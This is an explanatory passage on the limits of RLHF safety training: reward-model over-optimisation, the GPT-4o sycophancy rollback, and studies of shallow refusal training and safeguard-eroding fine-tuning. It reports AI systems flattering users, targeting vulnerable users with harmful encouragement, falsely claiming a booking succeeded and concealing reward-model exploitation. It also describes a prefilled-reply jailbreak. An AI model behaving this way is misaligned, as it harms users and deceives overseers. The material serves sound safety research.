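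Not all of these conflicts are the reward model's mistakes, because the human choices are noisy. GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the replies in 73% of pairs, and the researchers often couldn't distinguish the replies in the pairs they read either. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If half of the human choices were random and the reward model matched all the others, it would still disagree with the humans on 25% of pairs. The 26% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on this model's error rate than to a measurement of it, and it comes from one small model.

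The audit also found that, other things being equal, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, as intended. But eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than plain text, enough to offset more than a third of the penalty for harm. When Revel and colleagues used a language model to change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning, agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. The drop is small, but policy optimisation can find and exploit such weaknesses.

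### The over-optimisation curve

A reward model that is right on most replies can still be a poor target, because optimisation pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model overrates. Suppose that, after training on pairs like A and B, the reward model gives higher scores to summaries containing the phrase "offers no evidence". The language model may start adding the phrase to every summary, which raises the score but makes the summary false when a post links to a police report.

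Training has gone too far when the score keeps rising but the replies get worse. This is over-optimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the annotators. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked both scores. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

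gold score = d × (a − b × ln d), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are fitted numbers that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(a/b − 1). It returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The table uses the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, and an assumed score of 0.8 × d for the trained reward model.

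| KL divergence | Score from the trained reward model | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 6.4 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 0.79 |
| 144 | 9.6 | 0.07 |

Developers who track only the middle column would think the model was improving throughout, but by the last row almost all of the real improvement has disappeared.

Simple random error can't by itself explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality, so true quality would never decline as the score rose. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must be distributed differently or that another mechanism is at work. One plausible mechanism is that optimisation produces replies unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its errors are larger and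 all in the same direction.

More data and larger reward models gave better gold scores. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so its effect was like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias updated the laws in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained reward models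 of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula also accounts for the amount of preference data and explains 97–99% of the variation in the results.

Written criteria don't prevent over-optimisation either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and tested it on medical questions outside its training data. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The final gap between them was 44 points, which implies that the gold score fell to about 28%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

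The most practical answer is to collect new judgments on the retrained model's replies, as in the loop described at the start. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter language model, using a larger reward model in place of annotators. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, and the best results came from training each new reward model on the judgments from all rounds so far. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

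The simulated annotator in that study never missed a harm it was supposed to recognise, but human annotators do. If all ten annotators overlook the accusation in the bakery post, neither a new round of judgments nor a discount for uncertain rewards, such as Singha's, will correct the mistake.

### Does the model become safe or only look safe?

Two language models could write identical replies in every reviewed case but behave differently elsewhere. In those other cases, Model 1 follows the safety policy and Model 2 violates it, for example by encouraging a lonely user to stop taking medication. Annotators judge only the identical replies, so both models get the same reward. If developers calculate the KL penalty on the same prompts, both models also get the same penalty. The feedback therefore provides no basis for preferring Model 1.

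This thought experiment doesn't show that training is likely to produce Model 2. Training starts from a particular language model and changes it gradually, and a habit learned on the reviewed cases may well extend to others. The danger is greater when the feedback rewards Model 2's behaviour, which can happen when the people giving the feedback are the ones the behaviour pleases.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

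OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known example. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect mental health and encourage risky behaviour.

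The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, but users can also favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspects ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

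OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an example with invented ones shows how changing them can reverse which reply a model learns to favour. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.5 higher than a flattering one on the primary reward, and the flattering reply scores 0.8 higher on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, the honest reply leads by 0.24. If it makes up 50%, the flattering reply leads by 0.15. With β = 0.1, policy optimisation multiplies the odds of the honest reply over the flattering one by 11 in the first case and divides them by 4.5 in the second.

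None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead and finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

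This evidence comes from a widely used product, so it is more persuasive than most experiments, though OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs data to check it. The trial users' approval counted in favour of the launch, but the new reward had trained the model to win approval. The testers' vague discomfort proved more informative because it was independent of that reward.

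### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. Suppose a user writes, "The Orvani are behind the thefts, aren't they?" and nobody knows who is. Let *s* be the share of the starting model's replies that agree. After optimisation, this share changes by

s × (1 − s) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

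Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing replies, m₀ is the same average over correcting replies, and Z is the constant from the first section. Agreement increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, *s* is close to zero and there is usually little agreement to amplify.

Because e^(r/β) grows so quickly, a few very high rewards can outweigh a better average. Suppose every correcting reply has a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies have a reward of 0, but the tenth is warm and eloquent and has a reward of 3. Corrections then score higher on average, at 1 against 0.3, so a developer who compared averages would conclude that the reward model favours honesty. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, optimisation has these effects:

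| β | Replies that agree after optimisation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 26% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 71% |

Weak optimisation reduces agreement, while strong optimisation against the same reward more than doubles it. A spot check early in training could therefore give false reassurance.

Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreeing replies by a penalty just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the example with β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.86. To apply it, developers would need to recognise both that the user's belief is false and that the reply endorses it, which is hardest on the disputed questions where annotators need the most help. In the researchers' computational experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed behaviour in every configuration they tried.

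### Models trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when user ratings are the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. They trained it with KTO, which learns from single replies marked good or bad rather than from preference pairs.

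In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and gave high ratings to replies that supported them. At first, almost all of the chatbot's advice was appropriate. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users, and some replies explained how to carry out their plans.

The researchers then made most users sensible and only a small minority easy to influence. Even when 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them. Everyone else still received good advice.

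This is a version of Model 2 and is hard to detect. Reviewers who read 100 conversations chosen at random would have a 13% chance of finding none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial change from the original model. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved scores on safety tests. Using language models to filter out bad conversations worked better but sometimes left subtler forms of manipulation.

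The experiment shows that user ratings can produce targeted harm, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen. Language models simulated the ratings, and the researchers wrote the cues that identified vulnerable users, such as descriptions implying that a user was gullible or overdependent on the therapist. Real vulnerability is harder to recognise, though real conversations may be longer and contain more clues.

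The best defence of the fourth premise is that paid annotators who follow a safety policy are harder to exploit than users who rate their own conversations, because annotators have no wish to hear that stealing is a good idea. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction but accept that optimising for human feedback creates some incentive to mislead. Developers can also keep some tests separate from the reward. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and allow testers' doubts to block a release.

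Each new test makes Model 2 harder to produce by accident, because it has to match Model 1 on more cases. Researchers also test whether auditors can find a hidden fault directly. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model they had deliberately trained to exploit reward-model biases and conceal this. Four teams had investigated the original model in an earlier exercise. Such models show that a hidden fault like this is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it.

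Methods that find deliberately planted faults may miss accidental ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had identified a planted fault in another model almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on their own misleading models.

### Shallow safety training

Safety training is shallow when it changes how a reply begins but little of what would follow. The formula for the optimal model in the first section shows how this can happen. Suppose every refusal of a dangerous request has a reward of 1, every reply that complies has a reward of 0, and the first few words determine which kind of reply it will be. Optimisation then multiplies the probability of every refusal by one factor and the probability of every complying reply by another, smaller factor. The complying replies keep the same probabilities relative to one another, so once a reply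 has begun to comply, it is likely to continue just as it would have before training.

If the starting model refuses 20% of the time and β = 0.1, the optimised model refuses 99.98% of the time. But if an attacker starts the reply with "Sure, here are the steps", the model continues exactly as the starting model would have. It still has the dangerous knowledge and the ability to express it. Real rewards vary more than this, so real training also somewhat changes how the model continues after such an opening, but a high refusal rate doesn't show by how much.

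Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, can undo safety training. Customers often fine-tune a model for their own work, such as answering questions about insurance. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) describes earlier research in which 10 to 100 harmful examples were enough to break a model's safeguards while leaving its other abilities intact. In the paper's own experiments, even harmless examples made models more harmful in several categories. Such examples don't reward harm, but nothing in them trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests.

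Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, the success rate of harmful requests ranged from 0.3% to 8.7%. Afterwards it was 96–97% for every model.

Their defence adds a KL penalty that becomes stronger when the training material looks dangerous. A separate classifier gives each batch of examples a risk score *s* between 0 and 1, and the weight of the penalty is

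w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × s

The penalty has a weight of w, and the ordinary training loss has a weight of 1 − w. With invented limits of 0.1 and 0.9 on w, a batch about insurance with a risk score of 0.05 gives the penalty a weight of 0.14, so the model can learn freely. A batch of instructions for violence with a score of 0.95 gives the penalty a weight of 0.86, which keeps the model close to its safe starting point.

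With this defence, harmful requests succeeded 1.7–9.1% of the time after the same fine-tuning. An existing method that constrains training more uniformly allowed 4.3–14.0%, so it too prevented most of the damage. These results suggest that developers can avoid erosion when they control the fine-tuning, as on their own servers. Someone who downloads a model to remove its safeguards has no reason to use the defence.

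Erosion also matters to developers who never share their models. The loop retrains the language model repeatedly, and an update meant to improve its coding could weaken refusals it learned months earlier. The regression tests described in the previous section can catch this, but only for the cases they include.

### From chat to agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a booking system, to carry out a task in several steps. Annotators judged single replies in most of the studies described so far. Good behaviour in chat may not carry over to agents, because an agent can do harm through actions that don't appear in its messages.

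In an example from Williams and colleagues, a chatbot tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error. The user could read the chatbot's messages but not the error. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling. An annotator who saw only the conversation would have read a polite and apparently helpful reply.

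A failure rate that seems low for chat can also be unacceptable for an agent, because small risks accumulate over a long task. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps.

In other tasks, no single step looks harmful. Suppose a user asks an agent, one request at a time, to list the shops on Mill Street, find their owners, add the owners' home addresses, and keep only the Orvani names. Each request has innocent uses, but the result could help someone harass the Orvani at home. A reward model trained on separate replies has no examples that show how a series of such requests can be harmful.

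Company reports from 2025 and 2026 show that developers need separate evidence for such behaviour. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. It used tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress. The false booking would fall under these later tests, because the user had done nothing wrong. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a possible reason to block later launches.

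Sonnet 5 was reported in June 2026 to refuse more reliably in Anthropic's coding tool. That improvement could have carried over from chat or come from training on coding tasks. To test this directly, researchers could train a model only on reviewed chat replies, then give it the same forbidden goals as questions and as tasks with tools. If the model's compliance rates differed greatly between the two, that would count against the fifth premise.

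Instead of relying on safety training from chat to carry over, developers can show annotators the full record of an agent's actions and base the reward on their judgments. An annotator who could see the booking error would mark the false confirmation as a lie, and one who read all four requests about Mill Street might question the last one. Annotators would review more situations this way, but each judgment would require much more reading. They would still have no evidence of how the agent behaves with a tool it has never used.
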